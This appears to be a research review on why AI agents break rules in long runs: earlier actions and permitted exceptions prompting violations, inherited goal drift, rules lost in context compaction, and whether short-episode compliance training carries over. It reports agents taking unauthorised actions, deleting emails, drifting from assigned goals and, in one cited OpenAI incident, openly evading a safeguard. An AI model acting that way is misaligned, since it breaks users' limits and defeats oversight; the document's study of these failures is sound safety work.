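By step 250, the office agent's context includes a record of its 249 earlier actions. Language models readily pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, and the agent's past replies can work the same way because they look much like such examples. If the agent has bent a rule twice and explained each time why that was fine, it can repeat the act and reuse the explanation.

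Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found signs in agents' attention patterns that earlier replies influence later ones. Each new token attended unusually strongly to tokens at the same position in earlier replies. As the context grew, the share of attention going to earlier replies rose, while the share going to the user's input stayed about the same. Across eight sets of tasks, such as mazes and web navigation, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points with its whole history in view and 68.9 when the software cut the history back to the latest exchange each time it reached twelve exchanges.

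Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in models' past answers on a running-sum task. The more mistakes they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected. Both studies measured competence, and neither included a rule.

An earlier breach can make further breaches more likely, but it can't raise $h_k$, which covers only runs without a breach so far. Model A, the hypothetical agent with a steady 0.1% rate, breaks the rule in about 26% of long runs. If each breach led to another at the next conflict point 90% of the time, the share of runs with a breach would still be about 26%, but each lapse would average about ten breaches instead of one. Earlier conduct that breaks no rule, such as using a permitted exception, can raise $h_k$.

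Short training episodes give an agent little practice with either kind of record, and as training makes breaches rarer, the agent also gets fewer chances to practice recovering from one. The scoring can make this worse. If a grader subtracts 2 points when the agent has sent any message outside the company, a second message loses no more points, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to stop after the first.

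### One permitted exception

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correct decision can lead to a later violation. The agents worked through queues of ten requests, such as deleting old files or approving refunds. The seventh item was off limits, such as a file under a legal hold. The third was either an ordinary file or one whose legal hold had been lifted, so the agent could rightly delete it.

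All 13 models broke the rule more often after the permitted exception. Nemotron-3.5's violation rate rose from 5% to 53%, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 0.5% to 23%. The rise was tiny for some others, including Qwen3.8-27B, which went from 0% to 1.1%.

A single exception still had an effect eight items later, and four exceptions did little more harm than one, so the harm doesn't seem to build up gradually. In this respect, a long job is riskier mainly because it is more likely to contain an exception at all.

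To find the cause, Tian and colleagues edited the record so that the agent had skipped the permitted item instead of acting on it. This made the agent more likely to skip the forbidden item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had about a fifth of the effect, so the agents weren't just repeating their last action. The permitted item also had more influence when it resembled the forbidden one. Qwen3.5-4B never approved a forbidden $2,400 refund when the queue held no earlier exception, but did so 14% of the time after a permitted refund of $210 and 56% of the time after one of $2,150.

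Most of the models that were asked for a verdict before each action labeled the forbidden item as allowed. These models seem to have misjudged the item rather than knowingly broken the rule. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect.

The main experiments were a harsh test because the rule was unstated and the models' reasoning was off. But the effect also appeared in a customer-service benchmark with a stated rule and reasoning on. There, Nemotron-3.5's violations rose from 18 to 237 in 384 runs, and Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 2 to 19 in 768.

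Tian and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training eleven of the models to imitate a less affected one on queues that contained both a permitted exception and a forbidden item. After this training, nearly all of the models' runs were free of violations. When the training queues left out the exception, two Qwen models still improved, but granite-4.2-8B got much worse, following the rule in 42% of runs, down from 82% before any training. To fix this failure, the training episodes had to include the permitted exception, but they didn't have to be long.

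### Taking over a drifting record

Menon and colleagues (March 2026) studied records that contain a real departure from the assigned goal. They used the simulated investment fund of Arike and colleagues to test GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without "thinking" (written reasoning before acting). The agent's assigned goal was to maximise profit, while messages pressed it to care about emissions. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini showed no drift from that goal, apart from minor fluctuations.

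The researchers then gave each newer model a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal, and had the model continue the run for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking continued the drift and generally drifted further. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal.

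| Model | Takes over after 30 drifting steps | Its own goal is reversed | Follows the system prompt over the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Keeps the goal | Switches | Always |
| GPT-5-mini | Keeps the goal | Switches | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Recovers partly | Switches | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopts the drift | Switches | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Recovers partly | Switches | More often than without thinking |
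| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Drifts somewhat | Carries on as before | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | Carries on as before | Third best |

The last column comes from a direct test. The system prompt set the profit goal, the next user message ordered the agent to minimise emissions instead, and there was no other pressure. Developers train models to rank system instructions above a user's, but how well a model did so here was a poor predictor of its resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on this test and badly on inherited drift, while Gemini usually obeyed the user but resisted drift better than Qwen. The two GPT models did best on both, so the measures aren't wholly unrelated, but seven models are too few to estimate a correlation.

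In another experiment, the agent had to minimise emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then switch to pursuing profit without a reminder. When the newer models did the whole job themselves, they generally made the switch. After 16 steps, only Qwen and Claude without thinking drifted much. After 32 steps, Claude with thinking also did.

In the harder version, GPT-4o-mini completed the first phase and ten more steps before a newer model took over. After the 16-step phase, only GPT-5.1 and Gemini with thinking consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. After the 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 did, and it was the only model that held up in every version of the trading simulation.

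Most of the models that failed after the 32-step phase had understood the new goal. They put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the low-emission shares they had inherited, although the prompt told them to use the whole budget, including earlier investments. If the score counts these shares, it will tend to rise with the length of the first phase even if the agent's behavior doesn't change. Suppose each quarter's budget is the same, share values don't change, and GPT-4o-mini never switches to the new goal. A successor that buys correctly for ten quarters and sells nothing would finish with a drift score of 0.72 after the 16-step phase and 0.81 after the 32-step one. A higher score therefore doesn't show that the longer record had more influence on the agent's choices.

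Unclear instructions may also explain some of the failure to sell. In the first takeover experiment, GPT-5-mini kept fully to the goal only when the prompt spelled out that existing investments counted as part of the budget.

Models inherited much less drift in a simulated emergency room. Agents were told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while reports of deaths and bad publicity put pressure on them to treat the sickest first. Most newer models followed the instruction over 45 steps, but Gemini without thinking and Claude with thinking did not. When models took over a drifting run from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen showed notable drift. In the version where the goal changed, Gemini without thinking also failed to recover fully.

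Menon and colleagues think the simpler task is the main reason. The queue also turns over as doctors see patients, so there is probably less to undo than in an investment portfolio. In any case, many people would consider drift towards treating the sickest first an improvement, so these results measure obedience to an instruction rather than good conduct. (They also rest on five runs per condition, half as many as most of the trading results.)

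### What a borrowed record shows about an agent's own

The takeover experiments measure what a model does once it has a bad record, but not how often it would produce one. The newer models had zero drift over 30 steps, so they would rarely have produced a record like GPT-4o-mini's themselves. All the takeovers in the first experiment continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so repeating them ten times can't show how much the result depends on that record. The findings apply most directly when one model takes over another's work, for example after a mid-job upgrade.

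Goal reversal was the only test in which Menon and colleagues gave a model its own history. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarterly steps, the researchers rewrote its original system prompt to demand low emissions, without telling the model. The edited context then showed an agent that had apparently ignored its instructions throughout. Claude with thinking wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". Claude without thinking kept buying for profit, as did Qwen.

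This only approximates a real breach, because the earlier purchases were correct when the agent made them and its past replies refer to profit as the goal. The results also don't show that models are influenced more by their own record than by another model's. With thinking turned off, Gemini adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift but readily abandoned its own earlier course.

Tian and colleagues made a closer comparison by rewriting the agent's handling of the permitted exception as a third party's record. Most of the effect then disappeared in six of seven models, which suggests that an agent's own actions influence it more than a record of someone else's. The evidence is weaker because, in some models, adding a third-party record about an ordinary item also reduced violations. The result also did not extend to a new kind of task, approving timesheets.

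Agents can also commit the first breach themselves. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave purchasing agents a regulation on certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much as other suppliers. Pressure from employees could turn compliant agents into violators, but it could also return violators to compliance. An agent that has broken a rule therefore doesn't always keep breaking it, though the study doesn't show how readily an agent would correct itself without pressure.

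### A fresh look at the same evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of runs lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours in which models on security exercises acted against real outside systems. The models mostly took these systems to be part of the exercise. To test whether a model could have recognised that a system was real, the company showed individual tool results from one run to fresh instances of the same model, without the earlier context. The fresh instances read 79% of the results as signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for only 1% of its actions during the run.

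The two figures measure slightly different things. The researchers asked the fresh instances directly whether each result looked real, whereas the 1% counts the model's unprompted remarks. The model didn't address the question for 27% of actions, but it described the system as simulated in the remaining 72%, so the actions it didn't comment on are too few to explain the gap. A second model had spent part of its run checking whether its surroundings were real. It judged 31% of the evidence from that period to be real, compared with 66% for fresh instances.

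Fresh instances lacked both the agent's earlier actions and the original instructions' false statement that the model had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. The comparison therefore shows that the context as a whole changed how the model read the evidence, but not how much of the change came from its own earlier actions.

Anthropic's resampling experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the agent's own earlier actions. The researchers returned to points just before harmful actions, inserted a reminder of the task's limits, and let the model choose again. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the context, 55% when one of its own turns followed the reminder, and 40% when three did. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which continued activity overrides the instruction.

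Rules usually fade over much longer distances than three turns, which supports that explanation. But the model originally took the intervening turns without a reminder. If the researchers left those turns unchanged, the edited history shows an agent that reads the limit and ignores it, so the test may partly measure the effect of a breach created by the editing. Neutral turns of the same length would have been a useful control.

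Anthropic also notes that inserted text and simulated tool results can't fully reproduce the original environment, and that a resampled model may continue misconduct already in the transcript. It adds that replaying one model's history with a second model doesn't reliably show what the second would do from a fresh start. The takeover experiments have largely the same problems.

### Copying, motivated reasoning or trust

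Simple copying can't explain all of this. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave 17 models short histories of three harmful actions and asked them to choose the next step. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful action in 100 scenarios, even with reasoning off, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 76% of the time. Most models chose harmful actions far more often when they were also told to stay consistent with the history. But the harmful actions were blatant, such as buying leaked exam papers, and a model may reject a record like that more easily than one full of small, arguable exceptions.

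Motivated reasoning, in which an agent interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, fits parts of Anthropic's assessment better. At one decision point, when there were stronger signs that the system was real, the share of replies acknowledging that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer would stay private (27% of the time, compared with 13%). But when told directly that the system was real, the model no longer continued by its original route, so its stated belief did affect its actions. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

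An agent may also have good reason to trust an established record. A model that takes over in the trading simulation sees years of investments and the praise that follows drift, and might reasonably conclude that the fund has changed its policy. That would contradict the system prompt, but a new employee in the same position might also hesitate before selling everything.

Trust can also lead an agent to treat a single permission as a general one. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested models with transcripts or self-written notes from their own harmless earlier sessions. Every model took unsafe actions more often with its notes than with no memory. The rates with notes ranged from about 5% for Claude Fable 5 to about 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Notes that recorded a standing rule were especially harmful.

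Changing the author of a record would help tell these explanations apart. If an agent treats past decisions as evidence of what its employer allows, a colleague's decisions should influence it nearly as much as its own. The third-party result from Tian and colleagues is therefore some evidence against trust as the main explanation in their experiments, and for agents copying their own judgments. Motivated reasoning should also weaken when the agent has no unfinished task to protect, but neither Tian and colleagues nor Menon and colleagues varied whether it had one.

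Each explanation implies a different addition to training. An agent that copies its earlier conduct needs practice at stopping after a breach, and one that trusts its record too much needs cases where an earlier permission doesn't apply. An agent prone to motivated reasoning needs tasks with no legitimate solution. Anthropic reports less biased reasoning in a model version trained on more environments of this general kind. A developer could write any of these histories into a ten-step episode, but a scripted history may not influence an agent as much as one it has built up over 250 steps.

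## What happens to a rule when the context is compressed?

When a program compacts the context into a summary, the agent loses any rule that the summary leaves out. Programs such as Codex protect an agent's standing instructions from this loss. But suppose the office agent's rule came from a manager's opening message: "Please update the delivery dates for these orders, and don't email anyone outside the company."

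By step 100, the context has reached 50,000 tokens. The program sends the conversation to a summariser, usually the same model doing the work, with instructions to write a summary that will let the work continue. The summary might read: "Goal: update delivery dates for 46 parts orders. Orders 1–17 done. Supplier contacts are in the March email thread. Next: order 18." The program replaces the old messages with the summary and prompts the agent for its next action.

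The summary records the work adequately but omits the rule, so the agent at step 101 can't tell that there ever was one. The second compaction, after step 190, condenses the first summary and the newer messages, so it can't restore the rule unless somebody has repeated it. When the agent finds a delivery date missing at step 250, it knows where to find the supplier's address and has no instruction against using it.

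Some programs delete the oldest messages instead of summarising them, which always removes a rule given at the start. A summariser can also add a permission that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) tested agents that continued from summaries written by earlier agents. In the clearest cases, a user had granted and then withdrawn an approval, but the summary left out the withdrawal. Agents took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the original summaries, in 7 of 120 after the researchers neutralised the unsupported statements, and in none of 120 with the full history. All of the improvement came from one small model, gpt-oss-20b. Repetition may be part of the cause. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), which used purchasing histories, agents' rewritten notes wrongly authorised 17.5% of requests when two later messages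 had repeated an outdated permission, and about 0.5% when none had.

### How agents act once the rule is gone

Chen (2026) tested almost exactly the office agent's case in *Governance Decay*. In one of nine tasks, an agent has a rule against emailing anyone outside the company, does some unrelated work, and then gets a request that would break the rule. Four other tasks had similar organisation-specific rules, such as a spending limit. The last four involved actions that models often refuse even without a rule, such as revealing a customer's social security number. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect.

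The seven models never broke a rule with the full history in view, but they broke one in 30% of episodes after a single compaction. The study's 1,323 episodes cover seven conditions, so each overall rate is based on 189 episodes, and each model's rate per condition on only 27.

| Model | Violations if never given the rule | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
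| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 30% |

Compaction therefore undid nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect. Two models did worse after compaction than when they were never given the rule, perhaps because the summary made the forbidden request look like a normal part of the job. But for one of them, DeepSeek, the difference was 16 violations versus 10, which could easily be chance.

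Another model then judged whether each compacted context still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the rule had survived and in 38% of the 315 where it had not. These figures cover five models and include episodes with planted text meant to get the rule deleted. When three judges re-checked 81 episodes, the rates were 0% and 40%. By the statistical rule of three, the true violation rate could still be up to about 3% despite there being no violations in 90 episodes. The most direct evidence comes from GLM-5.1, which broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and 0% of the time after Chen put it back into the same summary.

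Violations rose by 50 percentage points for the organisation-specific rules and by only 6 for the others. Violations of the email rule rose by 62 points, one of the largest increases. Training has probably put limits such as protecting personal data into the weights, which compaction doesn't change.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, found the same pattern in 1,800 runs with five models and 16 kinds of simulated work. In one task, the agent had to prepare to reverse a faulty software release but leave the reversal to the release owner. The summary omitted that limit but mentioned that a direct reversal was possible, and the agent reversed the release. When the summary included the limit, the same model asked the owner first.

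Across four kinds of work, agents took unauthorised actions in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the limits, and in none when the summary kept the limits or the agents had the full history. Ying and colleagues call these actions "loss of control", which is a somewhat strong term for an agent that follows the instructions it has left. They chose these four kinds of work because violations had been common in them. Across ten kinds of work, the rate was 62%.

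After a fixed turn, the researchers' program always replaced the history with a summary that deliberately left out the limits. The 87% therefore measures what agents do after losing a rule, not how often real summaries omit one.

### How often summaries drop rules

*Lost in Context Compaction* reports that compaction preserved only 17% of users' rules on average. The researchers added one of 15 rules, such as an instruction to draft emails but never send them, to the first message of a long history. They then compacted the history and had a model check whether the rule was still there. The 17% appears to be a plain average over 24 combinations of method and type of history. The individual results vary widely, as the selection in the table shows.

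| Compaction method | Agent with tools | Research task | Mixed chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Under Anthropic's prompt, the summary should include anything that would help with continuing the task. The prompt from Pi, an open-source coding agent, also has a section for the user's constraints, which helped a lot except in the mixed chats. Those were unusually hard because the researchers built each 100,000-token chat from about 128 separate conversations, and a reader might reasonably assume that a rule from the first one had expired.

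The summaries were also very short, averaging about 1/182 of the original length. Rules survived more often when the summariser had less to condense. With Pi's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept an opening rule in 59% of 50,000-token agent histories, compared with 36% of 100,000-token ones. A longer summary seems to help too. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, survival rose from 23% to 88% and violations fell from 28% to 7%. The office agent's 5,000-token summaries would have far more room than any of these, so its rule may survive more often than the average rates.

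*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) followed stronger models through many successive compactions. The agents had to rebuild existing command-line programs under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on or wrapping the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65, even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

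Salle and colleagues conclude that losses compound because each new summary builds on the last. The losses do compound, but more slowly than a constant rate would imply. If every summary dropped remaining rules at the same rate as the first, about 2.9 of the three rules would be missing by the tenth summary. Either a rule that survives the first few summaries is fairly safe afterwards, or some models rarely drop rules. The average number of missing rules also rises partly because the mix of models changes. When compaction began at 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Opus about five times, so the later summaries come mostly from models that drop more rules.

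Summaries did better overall in real coding sessions, keeping 81% of the 269 still-applicable constraints that users had stated across 44 sessions. They lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what to change. The office agent's email rule is most like the limits on what to change. These figures are probably a better guide to ordinary use than the 17%, because real users chose the constraints and most of them concerned the task at hand.

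### Whether violations follow

A lost rule leads to a violation only if the agent later reaches a conflict point and would break the rule unless told not to. The experiments by Chen and by Ying and colleagues guarantee a conflict soon after compaction, but ordinary work doesn't.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent had started deleting emails from Yue's inbox despite an instruction to confirm before acting. The deletions reportedly began after compaction. In one of the more natural tests, *Lost in Context Compaction* recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b and 460 emails. The user asked the agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until instructed.

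The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. The summary had dropped the rule in 75 of the sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It also did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%). The difference is large, but the 100 sessions branch from only 20 summaries, so these rates are much less certain than they would be with 100 independent sessions.

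Salle and colleagues found a weaker link. In 60 programming runs that had followed the rules up to the first compaction, they checked for violations between each compaction and the next. Agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept. In the real coding sessions, they broke 29% of the dropped rules that came up again and 19% of the kept ones. Neither difference is statistically significant. Compaction can't be the main problem for Claude Opus 4.6, because 10 of its 12 rule-breaking runs broke a rule before the first compaction.

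The studies don't really conflict, because half of the constraints dropped in the real sessions never came up again, and many others probably required something a competent agent would do anyway. For instance, *Lost in Context Compaction* also tested 126 constraints from real software issues. Summaries kept at most 29% of them, but when given two options, models still chose the compliant one at least 80% of the time.

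The office agent has a definite conflict at step 250, after two compactions. If each summary has a 37% chance of dropping the email rule, the rule will be gone in about 60% of runs by then. If an agent without the rule emails the supplier 38% of the time, about 23% of runs will end in a violation, even if the agent never breaks a rule it can see. The two rates come from very different experiments, so this is only a rough indication of scale. But a developer who saw that 23% could easily mistake it for a failure of short-episode training to carry over, so a long-run test has to record whether the rule was still in the context when the violation happened.

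### The summariser and the acting model

Compaction did not appear to affect GLM-5.1's rule adherence in Chen's main experiment. To find out why, Chen had three models continue from one another's summaries, using only the organisation-specific rules. Each figure is the violation rate over 15 episodes.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
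| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's own summaries had protected it, but when it was given a summary written by DeepSeek, it broke the rule more than half the time. Claude was the most cautious of the three agents, yet its summaries were almost as dangerous as DeepSeek's. A developer who tests only how a model acts would miss the risk from the summaries it writes.

The table supports Chen's conclusion that the summariser drives the failures, but not the claim that the agent doesn't. The violation rate ranges from 9% to 60% across summarisers, averaged over the agents, and from 29% to 55% across agents, averaged over the summarisers.

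Ying and colleagues found an even wider gap between agents. When the limits were missing, the rate of unauthorised actions ranged from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for minimax-m2.7. In one task, hy4-preview and deepseek-v4-flash worked from the same summary, which left out an instruction not to suspend any accounts. Both drafted a recommendation to suspend five accounts. hy4-preview then asked the policy lead for approval, while deepseek-v4-flash suspended the accounts.

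### Keeping the rule outside the summary

The simplest protection is to have the program store the rules separately and reinsert them word for word after every compaction, which Chen calls constraint pinning. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. It worked equally well when the relevant rule was one of 16. It also didn't make agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

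An employer can get much of the same protection by putting the rule in the system message. In a test with three models, the program did not summarize the system message, and compaction added no violations when the rule was there. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool.

A system has to recognise a rule before it can pin it. *Lost in Context Compaction* used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting rule to a list, which the program then appended to the summary. The lists contained between 90% and 95% of the inserted rules. In the mixed chats, the list saved 90% of the rules, while telling the summariser to preserve every rule saved at most 38%.

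Even so, the small model missed about 12% of the rules about actions, which are often the most damaging to get wrong. It also reads only what users write, so it would miss a company policy that the agent found in a file.

A pinned rule can also go out of date. Suppose the manager later allows the office agent to write to one supplier. If the program keeps restoring the original ban and the next summary drops the exception, the agent will refuse to send a permitted email. The list in *Lost in Context Compaction* grows as users add rules, but the published procedure has no step for withdrawing one.

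### When the rule survives but has less effect

Compaction might also weaken a rule even if it preserves the wording, though the evidence for this is limited. The agent would lose its earlier refusals, the reasons for them and the exchanges that showed how seriously the user meant the rule.

The inbox test offers the best evidence. When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, compared with none before compaction. In one failure, it wrote something that resembled an approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool. But the summary may have caused these failures. In the session the researchers describe in detail, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting spam, which contradicts the rule. The agent was also further through the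 inbox by then and may have been more ready to act.

In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how agents finish tasks in simulated phone and web apps. They kept the agent's basic instructions the same and changed only the form of the history. With a heavily compressed summary, the agent ended the task in the required form 37% of the time, compared with 61% with the full history. Most of that gap arose because the agent failed to stop at all. When it did stop, it used the required form 84% of the time with the summary and 91% with the full history, which is only a small sign of weaker instruction-following.

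The clearest description of the problem is an anecdote from *CRITICAL*, a 2026 thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor. A user complained that the agent ignored its rules after compaction. A staff member replied that the rules stay in the system prompt, which Cursor doesn't summarise, but that models can follow them less well once a summary has replaced the conversation. The user later found another possible cause in the new version of Cursor, which introduced the rules as ones to follow "if appropriate".

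An agent can also lose its conclusions about how a rule applies. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a coding agent that had settled on a design just before its first compaction. It kept to the design in all 15 runs without compaction, but in only 13 of 35 after a standard summary. Most of the agents that departed from the design had returned to a doubt they had already resolved, and some treated the summary's mistaken verdict as their own finding. The study covered a single design decision, with no rule involved.

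Something similar could happen to the office agent. It might keep the ban on outside emails but lose the conclusion it reached at step 60, that a freight firm with a desk in the building counts as outside. At step 250 it would have to decide again, and might decide differently.

Most of the direct evidence suggests the opposite. Agents followed nearly every rule that Chen or Ying and colleagues preserved through compaction. In one part of *Lost in Context Compaction*, gpt-oss-120b could use tools freely and followed a rule more often after compaction. It did so 73% of the time with the full 100,000-token history and 99.7% of the time when the rule came straight after a summary, excluding replies too unclear to judge. The second arrangement puts the rule right next to the request, which probably explains much of the gain.

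None of these tests shows whether an agent still follows a surviving rule a hundred steps after compaction. A fair test would keep the rule's wording and its distance from the conflict the same, and vary only whether the text between them is the original history or a summary padded to the same length.

### What training the acting model can fix

Training can't make an agent follow a specific rule that is no longer in its context. Suppose one employer bans outside emails, another allows them, and the summary of the first job's context leaves out the ban. The agent's context may then be the same in both jobs, in which case it is equally likely to email a supplier in either. Training that makes it less likely to send that email for the first employer makes it equally less likely to send it for the second, who allows it.

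That can still be worth doing. An agent with a habit of asking before it takes a step it can't undo will cause less harm when a rule is missing, as hy4-preview did in the moderation task. But it will also ask unnecessary questions of employers who never had the rule. Almost everyone would accept being asked before the agent deletes a database, but many wouldn't accept it for routine emails to suppliers.

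Training could also teach an agent to check for lost instructions after compaction, if the software keeps the original text. Woolford and Suzuki encouraged this with a prompt that told the agent what compaction had removed and how to get it back. Six lookups then recovered the agent's earlier plan, and the agent kept to it in five of those cases. Without the prompt, no agent asked about its earlier decisions. Overall, 24 of 35 runs kept the design with the prompt and 20 of 35 without it, a difference too small to confirm that the prompt helped.

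Where the acting model writes its own summaries, better training could make it a better summariser. Ten-step scenarios can't do this, because they end before the first compaction. (A developer could instead put compaction inside the training episode.)

Rule-following training can most clearly help with failures in which the agent can see the rule and breaks it anyway. Ying and colleagues also recorded such failures in their first experiment. Agents took forbidden actions in 28 of 300 runs with every limit in view and no compaction, so pinning would not have prevented any of these violations.

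## Has compliance trained in brief episodes been shown to carry over to longer runs?

No published experiment appears to have trained a model in short episodes to follow rules even when doing so hurt its task performance, and then tested whether it still followed them in longer runs. A small or very recent study could exist, and developers may have run such tests without publishing them. Related studies have done parts of this experiment. Some train on short tasks and test on longer ones, but give the model no reason to break a rule. One trains a model that has a real incentive to break rules, but doesn't report how many steps its runs take. The rest train and test on runs of the same length, or change the kind of situation but not the length.

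### Short training with longer tests

The closest test in terms of run length is *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026). Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to follow procedures using simple arithmetic tools. In one procedure, the model fetches a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and adds up the results. Training tasks took 3 to 8 tool calls each, while test tasks required 2 to 50.

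A program checked each run against constraints on which tools the model called, in what order, how often and with what inputs. If constraint $i$ has weight $w_i$ and $V$ is the set of constraints that the run violated, the compliance score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A run that keeps every constraint scores 1, and this score made up half the reward in training. The other half depended on the answer and on how closely the run matched a correct run.

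Training raised average compliance on the longer benchmark from 0.56 to 0.78, and the share of correct answers from 13% to 57%. The trained model's compliance averaged between 0.77 and 0.85 on four sets of new short tasks, so it complied about as well on the longer benchmark as on the harder short sets.

Four procedures appear in both a short training version and a longer test version, which allows a closer comparison. Counting each procedure equally, the trained model's compliance averaged 0.80 on new short versions and 0.88 on the longer ones, so there is no sign here that compliance fell with length. The model also answered correctly more often on the longer versions (73% compared with 59%).

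But most of the longer versions aren't very long. By the published definitions, two of the four procedures need only five calls at the easiest level and nine at the hardest. The trained model averaged 8.4 calls on the four procedures and 9.1 on the whole benchmark. Either most of the benchmark is short or the model stopped early on the long tasks, and we can't tell which from an average over all lengths. The model still got no answers right after training on the procedure that combined nested loops with branching.

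The improvement over the original model is also hard to interpret. Before training, the model averaged 50.5 calls per test task because it kept cycling through the tools without making progress, and it broke ordering constraints on each cycle. Much of the gain probably comes from learning to carry out a procedure once and stop.

The bigger problem is that following the procedure was also the way to get the right answer, so the model had little to gain from breaking a constraint. Its high score therefore doesn't show that it would follow a rule that made the right answer harder to reach.

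*DIAL* (2026) goes from a single turn to ten. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small add-on that reads an instruction separately and adjusts the model's internal activations as it writes each token. The instructions ask for things like a Shakespearean style. The add-on trained only on single replies. In ten-turn conversations, its score over turns 2 to 10 was 0.65 lower than on the same requests asked alone. (The main tests of this kind use a scale from 0 to 2.)

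The add-on applies the instruction again at every token, so distance from the instruction can't explain this drop. Something else about the preceding conversation seems to have weakened the trained behaviour, perhaps the influence of earlier replies. However, expressing a style is very different from keeping a rule under pressure, and partial carry-over is not surprising when the training contained no earlier turns.

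### OpenAI's report from long runs

The most relevant statement about a frontier model comes from OpenAI, which wrote in July 2026 that its models "were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (a rollout is a run). It added that training a model for this ability produced one that stayed aligned through longer runs. OpenAI published no figures for either claim, and it didn't say how long the training episodes or test runs were or how it judged that a model had stayed aligned.

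The first claim is evidence that OpenAI's earlier training had not fully carried over to long runs. But it concerns memory, so it fits a failure to recall the rule at least as well as a failure to prioritize it. The second claim would be a case of carry-over if OpenAI trained the model on short exercises in recalling instructions. If it trained the model on long runs instead, the result shows that long training works at long lengths. OpenAI doesn't say in the statement which kind of training it used.

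Better memory is unlikely to solve the whole problem. The incidents behind the statement involved a model that kept looking for ways around technical restrictions where earlier models had given up. In at least one of them, the model openly described how it was evading a safeguard, which forgetting doesn't easily explain. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access, but it had also added new tests, a monitor that can pause a session and better controls for users, so the result can't be credited to the training alone.

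### Training against a real temptation

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) includes conflict tasks, which the procedure-following study lacks. Every conflict task can be completed within the rules, but some way of breaking them earns more reward than any compliant strategy. In one kind of task, the agent processes jobs using an outside service and has a fixed allowance of requests. If it exceeds the allowance, it gets more real work done and scores higher.

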